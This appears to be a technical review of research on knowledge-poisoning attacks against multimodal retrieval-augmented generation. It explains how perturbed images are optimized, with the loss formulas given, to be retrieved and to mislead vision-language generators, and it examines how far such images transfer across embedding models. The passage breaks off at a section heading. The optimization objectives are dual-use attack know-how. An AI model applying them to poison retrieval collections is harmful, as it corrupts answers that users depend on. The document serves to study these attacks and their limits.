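# Transfer of poisoned retrieval images across embedding models and closed generators

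## The retrieval pipeline and how transfer is measured

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents from an outside collection, and a language model then answers a question with those documents in its input. Multimodal versions search images as well as text, such as product photographs, scanned report pages, and encyclopedia pictures with their captions. Retrieval gives the system access to facts that its model never learned in training, but it also makes the answers depend on what the collection contains. Anyone who can add an item, by editing a public page that the system crawls or uploading a file to a company archive, can try to change those answers, an attack that researchers call knowledge poisoning.

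In one family of poisoning attacks, the attacker plants an image in the collection that a system searches. The attacker often prepares the image on an open model, because gradient-based methods need the model's internals, but the target system may run different models at every stage. The image *transfers* if it also works on that system. Published success rates differ in whether "works" means that the search step finds the image, that the answer is wrong once the image has been found, or both.

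### From query to answer

The system searches a *knowledge base* for evidence. The knowledge base may hold images alone or records that pair an image with text. An *embedding model* turns each stored item into a vector, a long list of numbers, usually ahead of time. When a user submits a query, the same model turns it into a vector too. The system then scores every stored item by its similarity to the query and fetches the k items with the highest scores. Published tests mostly set k between one and five. The *generator*, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input), receives the query and the fetched items and writes the answer.

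Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, a study of poisoned document pages, write these steps compactly. With q for the query, K for the knowledge base, E for the embedding model, S for the similarity score and G for the generator:

R(q, K) = the k images I in K with the highest S(E(q), E(I))

answer = G(q, R(q, K))

The most common choice for S is cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b, it is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. CLIP, an image-text model from 2021 that many systems still use, produces one vector per query and one per image, so the score is the cosine similarity of those two vectors.

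ColPali, an embedding model built for document pages, works by *late interaction*. It produces one vector for each token (word or word piece) of the query and many vectors for each page. The score, called MaxSim, takes each query vector, finds its best match anywhere on the page, and adds up these best matches:

MaxSim(q, I) = Σᵢ maxⱼ ⟨qᵢ, pⱼ⟩

Here qᵢ is the i-th query vector, pⱼ is the j-th page vector, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. In an invented example, a query has two tokens and a page has three vectors. The first token's inner products with the page vectors are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, and the second token's are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The page's score is the sum of each token's highest value, 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6.

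Systems also differ in what they embed. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two common arrangements. In one, a model writes a caption for each image and the system searches the captions. In the other, queries and images share one vector space and the system compares them directly. *FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used queries that pair a photograph with a question, and records that pair an image with a caption. Its standard system adds the image and text vectors on each side, then compares the sums. The arrangement matters to an attacker who controls only pixels, because pixels affect the score only through the caption when the system searches captions, and determine only part of the score when it adds image and text vectors.

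Many systems use a *reranker*, a second model that re-scores the retrieved items and passes only the best few to the generator. In *MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), the embedding model retrieves five image-text pairs. A vision-language model then judges whether each pair's image is relevant to the question, and the probability it assigns to "Yes" becomes the pair's new score. Only the top one or two pairs reach the generator.

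### What the attacker knows and changes

Ha and colleagues define white-box access to a model as access to its parameters, gradients and hyperparameters, and black-box access as access to its inputs and outputs only. Some threat models are stricter, such as the one in *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), where the attacker cannot even query the generator. A *closed generator*, which users reach only through a product or an interface, allows black-box access at best. Access can also differ between components. An attacker may have a complete copy of the embedding model, because its developer released it, but know nothing about the generator used with it.

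White-box access makes gradient optimization possible. For every colour value in the image, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the similarity to the target query. The attacker starts from an ordinary image, moves each value slightly in its helpful direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. In projected gradient descent, the standard algorithm, a bound limits how far any value may move from its starting point, and a projection step brings back any value that exceeds it. With a bound of a few percent of the brightness range, the image looks much the same to a person, but the model represents it very differently. This small optimized change is called the *perturbation*. Ju and colleagues replace the hard bound with a penalty on visible differences, which serves the same purpose.

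The same procedure can work on the generator, where it raises the probability of a particular answer. Shereen and colleagues add the two goals in one weighted loss, so that a single image works for both.

When the deployed model is unknown, the attacker optimizes the image on a *surrogate model*, an open model that stands in for it. An *ensemble surrogate* is a set of surrogates that the attacker optimizes on at the same time. Researchers then test the image on a *held-out model*, which they did not use to optimize it. *Retrieval transfer* means that the system still retrieves the image when it uses a held-out embedding model. *Generation transfer* means that the image still misleads a held-out generator when supplied as evidence.

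The part of a planted record that determines its retrieval rank can differ from the part that makes the answer wrong. The latter is called the *payload*, and it can be a perturbation, visible content in the image, or text attached to the image.

### Two conditions and three factors

Any such attack has to meet two conditions, which Shereen and colleagues take over from earlier work on poisoned text. Under the retrieval condition, the system must fetch the planted image for the queries that the attacker chose. Under the generation condition, the image must mislead the generator once it is in the input. Liu and colleagues state both as formulas. For a target query Q, a planted record P and an attacker-chosen answer A:

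Sim(f(Q), f(P)) > Sim(f(Q), f(D)) for every clean record D

VLM(Q, P) = A

Here f is the embedding function and VLM is the generator. As written, the inequality is stricter than an attack requires, because a system that fetches k items will fetch the planted record as long as fewer than k other records outscore it. The second formula is also narrower than the general case, because it requires one specific answer. Ju and colleagues, for example, plant accurately captioned images that contain no false statement. These irrelevant records cause wrong answers by pushing the useful ones out of the top three.

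A reranker adds a stage between the two conditions. For a single planted image, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is therefore a product of three factors:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(kept by the reranker, given retrieved) × P(answer misled, given kept)

This is the chain rule of probability, which does not require independence. In a system without a reranker, the middle factor is 1. If any factor is close to zero, the product is too.

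In an example with invented numbers, a knowledge base holds 10,000 clean images, the system fetches five, and a reranker keeps one. The attacker optimizes an image for one query on surrogate model A. Under A, the planted image scores 0.41 and the best clean image 0.34, so the planted image ranks first. Under embedding model B, which the deployed system uses, the planted image scores 0.22, the fifth-best clean image scores 0.61, and 3,400 clean images score above 0.22. The planted image therefore ranks 3,401st and never reaches the reranker or the generator. Only ranks can be compared across the two models, because a raw score of 0.41 is enough for first place under A but would miss the top five under B.

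Now let the attacker prepare one image for each of 100 queries, again with invented counts:

| Stage | System uses surrogate A | System uses held-out model B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved in the top five | 80 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Kept by the reranker | 60 of 80 | 3 of 4 |
| Answer misled | 45 of 60 | 2 of 3 |
| End-to-end success | 45% | 2% |

The reranker and the generator are about as easy to fool in both columns. Nearly the whole loss comes from the embedding model.

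Published figures from Liang and colleagues can be used to check the arithmetic. Their system had no reranker and fetched a single image, so two factors remain. Of three shared-space embedding models searching a knowledge base of 30,000 photographs, the one that retrieved the planted images least often ranked the planted image first for 66.75% of queries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the attacker's answer for 69.5% of queries when given the planted image directly. The product of these rates is 46.4%, and the lowest end-to-end rate measured for Claude across the three embedding models on the same photographs was 46.35%. For the embedding model that retrieved the planted images most often, the product is 84.05% × 69.5% = 58.4%, and the highest measured rate in the same setting was 58.97%.

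A match this close is not guaranteed. The last factor in the formula covers only the queries for which the image reached the generator. Multiplying two averages from separate tests therefore gives the right result only if images that are easy to retrieve are as likely to mislead the generator as the rest. This was approximately true in this experiment. It may not be true when the same perturbation has to both get the image retrieved and mislead the generator, and improving one weakens the other.

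### What the published rates count

The *poison hit rate at k*, which Ju and colleagues write as H@k, is the share of target queries for which at least one planted item is among the first k retrieved. It measures only the first factor and depends heavily on k. When Shereen and colleagues optimized images for a single query with full access to ColPali, 40% to 60% of the images ranked first and 80% to 100% ranked in the top five. Each of these figures is based on five starting images, so one image changes it by 20 percentage points.

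A high hit rate can come from testing only the model that was attacked. *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that one planted page reached the top ten for 41.86% of unseen queries under DSE, an embedding model for document screenshots. The attack targeted DSE itself, so this figure shows that the page generalized to new queries but does not measure transfer to other models.

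Metrics with similar names can also have different denominators. Liu and colleagues' retrieval rate seems to be the share of fetched records that are planted. In one test, the system fetched three records per query, and a filter removed duplicate images, leaving one planted record per query. The rate fell from 1.00 to 0.33, as it would if one of every three fetched records were planted. In that case, the hit rate at 3 would still be 1.00. Ha and colleagues compute their retrieval figure on the records that the generator receives, so in their runs with a reranker it combines the first two factors.

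To study the generator separately, researchers skip the search and supply the planted image themselves, a method called *forced retrieval*. Shereen and colleagues mark such results "@-1". Forced retrieval isolates the last factor, but it favours the attacker because the planted image is the only evidence the generator receives. Liang and colleagues found that, in 180 cases where the planted image ranked first, average success fell from 70.6% with that image alone to 63.1% when the generator also received the next two images. An attack can also score high under forced retrieval even if it would never succeed in use. In one set of tests by Shereen and colleagues, images optimized on the right generator but the wrong embedding model never reached the top five, yet under forced retrieval the answers came close to the attacker's text.

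Studies also differ in what they count as a misled answer. Some require the attacker's chosen answer, and others accept any wrong one. Ha and colleagues report enough data to compare the two measures. On 125 questions, with optimized images, no reranker and LLaVA (an open vision-language model) as the generator, the share of correct answers fell from 56.8% to 11.2%. The attacker's answer appeared in 56.8% of cases, and the remaining 32.0% were wrong in some other way. Counting every wrong answer as a success would give a success rate of 88.8%, but 43.2% of the answers were already wrong before the attack.

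Ju and colleagues address that last problem by counting only queries that the generator answered wrongly without retrieval and correctly with clean retrieval. This excludes errors that the attack did not cause, but it also shrinks the sample. An attack succeeds if a planted record is among the fetched items and the answer becomes wrong. With CLIP as the embedding model and LLaVA as the generator, 100 of 1,000 queries qualified, and the attack succeeded on 81 of them. Accuracy over all 1,000 queries fell from 17.7% to 6.3%, so the 81% success rate alone would exaggerate how many answers changed.

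The restriction also excludes every query that the generator can answer from memory. Liang and colleagues tested such queries with a different attack and with retrieval forced, and found that the ability to answer from memory gave only modest protection. On average over six generators, the planted image still produced the attacker's answer for 62.4% of these queries, compared with 69.8% of all queries.

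Shereen and colleagues score answers by their embedding similarity to the attacker's target text, with 1 for a verbatim match, so their scores are not success rates. When the target was a plausible wrong answer, images that failed to transfer still averaged 0.46, presumably because such an answer resembles the right one in topic and wording. A score near 0.46 with that kind of target therefore indicates a failed attack, not success on 46% of queries. When the target was a stock refusal to reply, failed images averaged about zero.

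### Four checks on a claim of transfer

Papers use "black-box" for attacks that differ in which component was unknown to the attacker. Ju and colleagues had no access to the generator but full access to the embedding model's image branch, so their main results demonstrate generation transfer but do not establish retrieval transfer. The perturbed-image attack of Liu and colleagues assumes the same division of access. Shereen and colleagues use "complete transfer" when both the embedding model and the generator differ from the surrogates, and "component-wise transfer" when exactly one of them does. For ensembles, "in-set" means that the deployed models were among the surrogates, and "out-set" means that they were not. Only out-set results measure transfer to held-out models, while in-set results show what an attacker gains by guessing the deployed models correctly.

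A picture that is already on topic may rank well under any competent embedding model, so its rank alone is not evidence that the perturbation worked. Testing an unoptimized version of the image separates the two effects. Ha and colleagues planted generated pictures that matched the query, both with and without a perturbation optimized on CLIP. Under CLIP, the perturbation raised the share of planted pictures in first place from 36.0% to 88.8%. Under OpenCLIP, a related model that was trained separately and not used in the optimization, the share rose from 44.8% to 52.8%. The perturbation's transferred effect was therefore about eight points, and the picture itself accounts for most of the 52.8%. Ju and colleagues started from images unrelated to the query, and neither the untouched images nor versions with random noise reached the top three in any of 1,000 queries.

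A planted image becomes harder to retrieve as the knowledge base grows, because its score stays fixed while each added item might outscore it. Liang and colleagues measured this decline with a CLIP model on one photo collection. The planted image ranked first for 88.65% of queries among 1,000 images, 74.60% among 10,000 and 66.75% among 30,000. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Visual Document Retrieval with Late Interaction* (2025) documents that ColPali's clean retrieval also degrades as the collection grows, so a fair reading compares the poison hit rate with clean recall at the same size. The content of the collection matters too. Liang's team took its background photographs from general-purpose datasets that were not gathered around the target questions. Thirty thousand images on the same subject as the query would presumably be harder to outrank.

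An attacker who also writes the text attached to an image can use that text to raise the record's rank, influence a reranker and state the false answer, without help from the pixels. In the attack of Liu and colleagues, the text begins with the target query, followed by a description that leads to the wrong answer. One variant plants an exact, unperturbed copy of the user's query image, so its success on closed generators comes from the text. When Ju and colleagues adapted earlier methods of this kind to a system that writes its own captions, the methods' average success rate was 2.3%.

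The five studies that supply most of the evidence differ on all four points:

| Study | Unknown to the attacker | Unoptimized control | Knowledge base | Author of attached text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | Reranker and generator; embedding model too in the OpenCLIP test | Yes | 229 and 2,115 records | Attacker |
| Liu and colleagues | Generator; embedding model known for the perturbed images | Yes | 335,135 and 481,782 records | Attacker |
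| Shereen and colleagues | Varies from nothing to every model | For the answers | 1,000 and 1,538 pages | No attached text |
| Liang and colleagues | Every model | No perturbation; visible edits compared with clean originals | 1,000 to 30,000 images | The system, where captions exist |
| Ju and colleagues | Generator | Yes | 481,782 records | The system |

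## Perturbed images tested on embedding models they were not optimized for

Three research teams optimized images on one embedding model, then tested whether a system with a different embedding model would retrieve them, and their results disagree. Shereen and colleagues never got a perturbed page into the top five under a held-out model. Ju and colleagues got a perturbed photograph into the top three for 3% of queries. Ha and colleagues reached 82.6% on one set of questions, although the same images reached 58.8% on those questions without perturbation. The attacks start from different images and aim at different targets, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

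### What each attack optimizes

Ha and colleagues use the simplest objective. Their system takes a question in words and compares its vector with the vectors of the stored pictures, so captions have no influence on the first search. For each question, the attacker has a language model write a plausible but false caption and an image generator draw a matching picture. The picture is therefore on topic before any optimization begins. The perturbation then raises

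cos(f_I(I), f_T(Q))

where I is the picture, Q is the question, and f_I and f_T are the embedding model's image and text encoders. This is their *localized* attack, with one planted record per question.

Their *globalized* attack makes one image serve every question. It starts from random noise, and the attacker raises the sum of the similarities to all the questions in the set:

Σᵢ cos(f_I(I), f_T(Qᵢ))

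This can work on CLIP because CLIP places questions in one region of the vector space and pictures in another. A picture perturbed so that its vector falls in the questions' region is closer to every question than ordinary pictures are.

Shereen and colleagues plant a page image, and their starting page is irrelevant to every query in the test set. They divide the queries into targets, Q⁺, and the rest, Q⁻, and minimize

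L_R = Σ S(E(q⁻), E(I)) − Σ S(E(q⁺), E(I))

The first sum runs over the non-target queries, Q⁻, and penalizes the page's similarity to them. The second runs over the target queries, Q⁺, and is subtracted, so the loss falls as the page becomes more similar to them. The penalty is meant to keep the attack stealthy, since a page that turned up in unrelated searches would attract attention. In the targeted tests, the planted page never turned up in unrelated searches. In the universal version of the attack, every query is a target, so the first sum disappears and the objective is much like the globalized one above. The same perturbation also has to mislead the generator.

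The system that Ju and colleagues attack compares summed image and text vectors and writes the captions itself, so the attacker controls only the image half of a planted record. The planted pictures start out unrelated to the query, and an accurate caption of an unrelated picture pulls the record away from the query. To compensate, the optimization continues past the point at which the image alone would rank first:

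L_r = max(0, b + κ − s)

Here s is the similarity between the planted image and the query, b is the highest score of any clean record for that query, and κ is a safety margin. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.50 and κ is 0.20. An image with a similarity of 0.55 already beats every clean record, but its loss is still 0.15. The loss reaches zero only when the similarity reaches 0.70, and the extra 0.20 is meant to offset the drop in similarity that the caption will cause.

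Two more terms keep the planted record inconspicuous. One penalizes visible changes, and the other rewards keeping the image's original caption likely under the captioning model. Ju and colleagues tested the caption term in the hardest case, where a single model both searches and writes captions. Without the term, almost every perturbed image received a different caption from the original. With it, 73.2% of captions stayed identical when the model was BLIP and 79.4% when it was CoCa. They also built a shared version of the attack, which groups related queries into 25 categories and aims three images at the average query vector of each category.

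### Ranks on the model the attacker used

A perturbed image's failure on a held-out model is informative only if the image ranked well on the model it was optimized for. For page images, that depends on the embedding model and on how many queries one image is meant to match. Shereen and colleagues compared three embedding models: CLIP-L, the large version of CLIP, with 0.4 billion parameters; ColPali, with 3 billion; and GME, with 2.2 billion. GME is based on the vision-language model Qwen2-VL and, unlike ColPali, produces a single vector per page.

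The table gives the share of target queries for which the planted page ranked first among 1,000 clean pages, with the top-five share in brackets. The attacker had full access to the embedding model in every case. The ranges cover the three generators used in the joint optimization.

| Queries that one page has to serve | CLIP-L | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% (100%) | 40–60% (80–100%) | 60–80% (100%) |
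| Two unrelated | 100% (100%) | 50–60% (70–80%) | 40–50% (60–70%) |
| Five related | 80–88% (80–92%) | 12–20% (56–72%) | 20–24% (56–68%) |
| All | 90–98% (99–100%) | 0% (5–6%) | 0% (13–19%) |

The last row counts only queries that the attacker had not used in the optimization. The universal attack rarely succeeds on ColPali or GME even when the attacker has their weights, so only universal pages optimized on CLIP-L are of much use for testing transfer. Results were similar on a second collection of 1,538 pages from restaurant companies' sustainability reports. The universal page ranked first there for 71–73% of queries under CLIP-L, 4–5% under ColPali and none under GME, while pages aimed at one query ranked first every time under all three.

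CLIP-L was also the worst of the three at retrieval before any attack, ranking a relevant page first for 21% of the test queries, compared with 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME. A planted page may therefore have faced weaker competition under CLIP-L than under the others.

Ha and colleagues tested their attacks on two sets of questions, MultimodalQA (MMQA) and WebQA. In their localized attack on CLIP, the perturbed image was on average 31.2% more similar to the question than the correct image was on MMQA, and 40.7% more similar on WebQA. Their globalized attack, with five planted noise images, cut the retrieval of correct records from 83.2% to 1.6% on MMQA and from 60.3% to zero on WebQA.

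Ju and colleagues attacked three models: a CLIP-based model from the UniIR project, which handles queries that mix images and text; SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP; and a smaller version of CLIP. When they planted one image per query and counted only the top record, the hit rates were 98.1% for UniIR, 71.9% for SigLIP and 81.1% for CLIP. Images shared by a whole category had lower hit rates of 85.7%, 48.1% and 35.2%, respectively.

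Ju and colleagues optimized separate images for each of three embedding models, as the attacker's access allowed, so their high rates on all three do not show that one image works on all of them. Liu and colleagues also replaced their system's embedding model with ViT-B-32 or ViT-H-14 in some tests. Their perturbed-image attack assumes that the attacker has the deployed embedding model, so they presumably optimized new images for each replacement. Such results show that a method works on several models, but they would measure transfer only if the images had stayed the same.

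### Page images under a different model

When Shereen and colleagues changed only the generator, pages aimed at a single query ranked first in 76% of cases and in the top five in 98%. When they also changed the embedding model, both rates were 0%.

The 76% and 98% rates serve as a control. The generator plays no part in the search, so changing it should not affect the ranks, and these rates do equal the averages of the full-access results in the first row of the table above. The planted pages were therefore effective, and changing the embedding model was enough to make them useless. Changing only the embedding model also gave a rate of zero.

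All the single-query pages seem to target the same query. Three embedding models, three generators and five starting pages gave 45 optimized pages, and testing each on the two other embedding models makes 90 trials. If the team ran every combination, all 90 failed. That is good evidence for this query, but the rate might differ for another query with weaker competition from the clean pages. The team did not test transfer for pages aimed at several queries because the single-query results were so poor, and it reported transfer only for the 1,000-page collection.

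The universal pages did no better under held-out models, ranking first for 0% of queries and in the top five for 0%. These averages pool pages from all three embedding models, and those from ColPali and GME had already failed under the models they were optimized for. But an average that rounds to 0.00 is below 0.5%, so if the three sources count equally, the CLIP-L pages reached the top five for less than 1.5% of queries under held-out models, compared with at least 99% under CLIP-L itself.

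Some of the black-box attacks that Shereen and colleagues aim at particular queries work, but none of these relies on a perturbation transferring to an unknown embedding model. The paper's abstract can give a different impression by reporting robustness to black-box attacks "in the universal setting", which suggests that they work against particular queries. One kind of successful attack optimizes the perturbation on a set of models that includes the deployed one. The other plants unperturbed pictures with readable text, drawn by a commercial image generator. When Gemini 2.5 Flash drew the pictures, they reached the top five every time under all three embedding models.

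### On-topic pictures under a relative of CLIP

The localized attack of Ha and colleagues gives the most favourable published evidence for transfer. The rates below are for the system without a reranker. The effect is much larger on WebQA than on MMQA.

| Share of questions with the planted picture retrieved | CLIP (used to optimize) | OpenCLIP (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| MMQA, no perturbation | 36.0% | 44.8% |
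| MMQA, with perturbation | 88.8% | 52.8% |
| WebQA, no perturbation | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| WebQA, with perturbation | 99.8% | 82.6% |

On WebQA, the perturbation added 41.7 points under CLIP and 23.8 under OpenCLIP, so 57% of its effect carried over. On MMQA, it added 52.8 points under CLIP and 8.0 under OpenCLIP, so only 15% carried over.

The WebQA result also has much stronger statistical support. WebQA has 1,261 questions, and the perturbation brought roughly 300 more planted pictures into the results. MMQA has 125 questions, so its eight-point gain is a net increase of only ten pictures. That could be chance if the perturbation also pushed many planted pictures out of the results.

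Part of the gap between the two datasets may come from how many records the system fetches. It fetched one per question for MMQA and two for WebQA, because MMQA questions usually need one record and WebQA questions often need two. A picture ranked second therefore counts as a hit only on WebQA.

The transferred perturbation often brought the planted picture into the results but seldom pushed the correct records out. On WebQA under OpenCLIP, it raised the planted pictures' hit rate by 23.8 points but lowered recall of the correct records by only 6.8 points, from 45.6% to 38.8%, so many of the extra planted pictures must have taken places that correct records did not hold. Under CLIP, the same perturbation lowered recall of the correct records from 50.5% to 10.9%.

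Ha and colleagues call the localized attack "highly transferable", citing the drop in recall from clean retrieval. With a reranker that reads captions, perturbed images lowered recall of the correct records on MMQA by 56.0 points under OpenCLIP, while unperturbed images lowered it by 45.6 points in the same system. Most of the drop therefore came from planting a relevant-looking image with a false caption, which an attacker can do without a surrogate model.

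They also state that the localized attack transfers across four embedding models, including SigLIP, which the attacker had no access to. Those results need the same comparison with unperturbed images, because an unperturbed generated image of the right subject should rank fairly well under SigLIP too.

Ha and colleagues report that the globalized attack transfers less well between embedding models than the localized attack does. The globalized attack uses a noise image with no relevant content, so any rank it achieves on another model must come from the optimization.

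### Unrelated photographs in a large collection

Ju and colleagues optimized pictures on one of three embedding models and tested them on the others. They planted three pictures per query in a knowledge base of 481,782 clean records, and at least one of the three ranked in the top three results for 3% of queries (the hit rate at 3). On the models the pictures were optimized for, a single picture had ranked first for 72% to 98% of queries, a harder test because there was only one picture and it had to rank first.

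The 3% is evidence of some transfer, since the unoptimized pictures never reached the top three. But an attacker who does not know the embedding model would still fail on about 97% of queries.

Other changes weakened the attacks much less, as long as the embedding model stayed the same. Ju and colleagues took 100 successful attacks and processed the planted pictures as an ordinary upload system might. The system still retrieved the pictures for 98 of the 100 queries after JPEG compression, 97 after a slight blur, 98 after a small crop, and 79 after shrinking and re-enlarging. When the team reworded the questions, 84.4% of the successful attacks still succeeded on average. When Shereen and colleagues reworded their queries, the pages for CLIP-L and GME kept their ranks, but the rate at which pages ranked first under ColPali fell to 20%.

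Ju and colleagues also placed their pictures in the collection of another dataset, WebQA, whose queries are text only, and kept the same embedding model. When the search used only the images of the stored records, planted pictures reached the top three for 85.3% to 98.5% of queries. When captions counted for half of each record's vector, as in the test across embedding models, the range was 17.9% to 27.3%. This range is only loosely comparable with the 3% in that test, because here any planted picture counted as a hit and the queries were of a different kind. The comparison suggests that captions account for much of the failure, and that changing the embedding model reduces retrieval more than changing the collection does.

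### Why the findings differ

The tests on held-out models differ in nearly everything that could affect a rank:

| Test | Embedding models | Starting image | Clean items | Places that count | Gain from the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shereen and colleagues, one query | CLIP-L, ColPali, GME | Irrelevant page | 1,000 | 5 | None |
| Ha and colleagues, MMQA | CLIP to OpenCLIP | Generated, on topic | 229 | 1 | 8.0 points |
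| Ha and colleagues, WebQA | CLIP to OpenCLIP | Generated, on topic | over 2,000 | 2 | 23.8 points |
| Ju and colleagues | UniIR, SigLIP, CLIP | Unrelated photographs | 481,782 | 3 | 3 points |

The same degree of transfer can look like success or failure depending on the size of the collection. Suppose a planted image outscores 99.9% of the clean items under the held-out model. It will usually rank first among 229 records. In a collection of 1,000 pages, about one page will score higher, so the image is safely in the top five. About two will score higher in a collection of 2,000 records, which puts the image on the edge of the top two. In a collection of 481,782 records, about 480 will score higher, and the image has no realistic chance of reaching the top three. Collection size alone should therefore explain some of the gap between the 3% of Ju and colleagues and the rates of Ha and colleagues.

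Collection size cannot explain the zeros for page images. The page collection held 1,000 pages, less than half the size of the WebQA collection, and any rank in the top five counted. An image misses the top five only if it scores below the best 0.5% of the pages, so the transferred pages were not close.

Enlarging the collection may also lower the ranking of a relevant image less than that of an irrelevant one. In the tests by Liang and colleagues described earlier, planted images ranked first only about a quarter less often when the collection was thirty times larger. These images were edited photographs that suited the query, with no perturbation that could fail on a different model.

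A second possible explanation is that perturbations may transfer more easily between similar models. CLIP and OpenCLIP share a design and a training method, and differ mainly in their training data. The page-image tests measured transfer between much less similar models: CLIP-L and two models built from vision-language models, one of which compares many vectors per page.

The results of Ju and colleagues fit this account less well. All three of their models are CLIP or close relatives of it, yet the hit rate was 3%. They give one figure for all pairs of models, so one pair could have done better than that. If the 3% is a plain average over the six combinations of source and target, and all the hits came from the two combinations of UniIR and CLIP, those two would average 9%, still far below 82.6%. Similarity between models may help, but it does not seem to be enough for an unrelated picture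 in a large collection.

The starting image may matter more than either. A perturbation can still raise an image's score slightly under another model, but whether that is enough for retrieval depends on how low the score was to begin with. In a made-up example, the best clean record scores 0.30 under the held-out model, and the transferred perturbation adds 0.03 to any image's score. An on-topic picture that starts at 0.29 rises to 0.32 and ranks first, while an unrelated picture that starts at 0.12 rises to 0.15 and stays far down the list. The perturbation transfers equally well in both cases, but the hit rate changes only for the on-topic picture. OpenCLIP retrieved about half of the generated pictures without any perturbation, so many of the rest were probably close to the threshold.

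The two attacks by Ha and colleagues are the closest to a controlled comparison of starting images. Both use CLIP as the surrogate and draw on the same collections. The localized attack, which starts from an on-topic picture, transfers better than the globalized attack, which starts from noise. The comparison is imperfect because the globalized image also has to work for every question at once, which is harder on any model.

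An experiment to separate these explanations would have to change one factor at a time. The most useful one would put Ha and colleagues' generated pictures, with and without the perturbation, in a collection as large as Ju and colleagues', and search it with both CLIP and OpenCLIP. If the gain from the perturbation stayed near 24 points under OpenCLIP, the starting image would be the main explanation for the disagreement. If the gain shrank to a few points, the high WebQA figure would be due more to the small collection.

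## Why a perturbation loses its rank in another embedding model

A perturbation can move an image's vector far in the model the attacker optimized it on but barely move it in another. The poisoning studies offer explanations for this but have tested few of them. The best-known explanation, a gap between text and image vectors, accounts for how one image can match many queries in CLIP, but not for why images aimed at a single query fail in other models. Experiments on image classifiers suggest another cause, which is that two models can agree on ordinary images and still respond differently to small changes in the pixels.

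### The gap between text and image vectors

CLIP's text and image vectors occupy two separate regions, a separation called the *modality gap*. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured it in *Mind the Gap*, using 5,000 photographs and their captions. With every vector scaled to length 1, the average image vector and the average caption vector were 0.82 apart. Each group was also tightly bunched. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions, compared with about zero for random directions.

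Treating the vectors as points on a globe shows how this helps an attacker. Suppose every query lies within 20 degrees of the north pole, and every ordinary image lies within 20 degrees of a point that is 80 degrees from the pole. No ordinary image can be closer than 40 degrees to any query. If the attacker moves one image's vector to the pole, it is within 20 degrees of every query and ranks first for all of them. If images and queries were mixed together, the same image would usually not rank first, because most queries would have a relevant image closer to them.

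The CLIP measurements give a rough idea of the advantage. For a large set of unit vectors whose average pairwise cosine is c, the average cosine between the vectors and their common centre is √c. An image at the centre of the caption region would therefore have an average similarity of √0.51, or about 0.71, to the captions. The figure for an ordinary image and a random caption follows from the distance between the two centres, if all three measurements describe the same vectors:

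average similarity = (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²) / 2 ≈ 0.15

A matching image scores above 0.15, but it is also separated from the text region by the gap. Pixel changes may not move an image to the exact centre of that region, but they evidently bring it close enough for the universal pages described earlier to succeed under CLIP-L.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap, but the geometric argument depends only on the gap's existence. Liang, Zhang and colleagues trace it to the encoders' random starting weights. Even an untrained encoder's outputs fall within a narrow cone, and 25 random starts produced 25 different cones. Contrastive training, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart, then preserves the separation. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, because the gap still appeared in a simulation that removed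 the other proposed causes. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including insufficient training and flawed training data.

### Maps of three embedding models

Shereen and colleagues used UMAP to draw two-dimensional maps of the query and page vectors of CLIP-L, ColPali and GME, using 100 samples from their 1,000-page collection. UMAP is designed to keep neighbouring items close together on the map. Queries and pages formed separate clusters under CLIP-L but not under ColPali or GME, where no single area contained all the queries. The team suggests that this "might explain" why a universal page works on CLIP-L but rarely on the other two.

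The maps are weak evidence for that explanation. UMAP distorts distances, so a gap on the map does not measure the distance between the original embeddings. To draw each ColPali item as one point, the team had to average the MaxSim scores from query to page and from page to query, although the search uses only the query-to-page score. CLIP-L's weaker clean retrieval is another possible reason for its vulnerability.

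A larger problem with using the maps to explain transfer is that they concern an image that has to match every query, on a model the attacker knows. Pages aimed at one query ranked well under all three models when the attacker had the weights, so they did not need a modality gap. They still failed whenever the embedding model changed, including from GME to ColPali, where neither map shows a gap.

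### Replacing ColPali's similarity function

MaxSim may also be why ColPali resists universal pages. Shereen and colleagues replaced it with three other functions and recorded how often the planted page ranked first. They ran each test with and without text accompanying the page image in ColPali's input.

| Function | Score for a page | First place, image and text | First place, image only |
|---|---|---|---|
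| MaxSim | Best match for each query vector, summed | 0% | 0% |
| AvgSim | Average match in place of the best one | 25% | 25% |
| SoftMaxSim | Softmax in place of the maximum | 15% | 5% |
| CosAvg | Cosine of the averaged query and page vectors | 5% | 5% |

The team concludes that MaxSim is only partly responsible for the robustness. The test set has only 20 queries, so if each figure comes from one planted page, 25% is five queries and 5% is one.

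Some algebra suggests a narrower reading of the AvgSim result. With n page vectors pⱼ and their average p̄, the average match simplifies to a single inner product:

Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ ⟨qᵢ, pⱼ⟩ = ⟨Σᵢ qᵢ, p̄⟩

For a given query, AvgSim therefore ranks pages by the cosine that CosAvg uses, multiplied by the length of p̄. That length is close to 1 when a page's vectors all point the same way and small when they point in many directions, as they probably do on a page with varied content. An attacker can therefore raise a page's AvgSim score by aligning its vectors with one another, which does not in itself help under CosAvg. This may be why the rate is 25% under AvgSim and 5% under CosAvg. If so, much of the effect comes from AvgSim's missing normalization and is weak evidence about the protection that MaxSim gives.

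The replacements may also have made clean pages easier to outrank, because ColPali was trained with MaxSim and probably ranks them less accurately under any other function. Like the maps, the ablation tests a universal page optimized on the model under attack, so it does not measure transfer.

### Pushing a match away and pulling an image to the top

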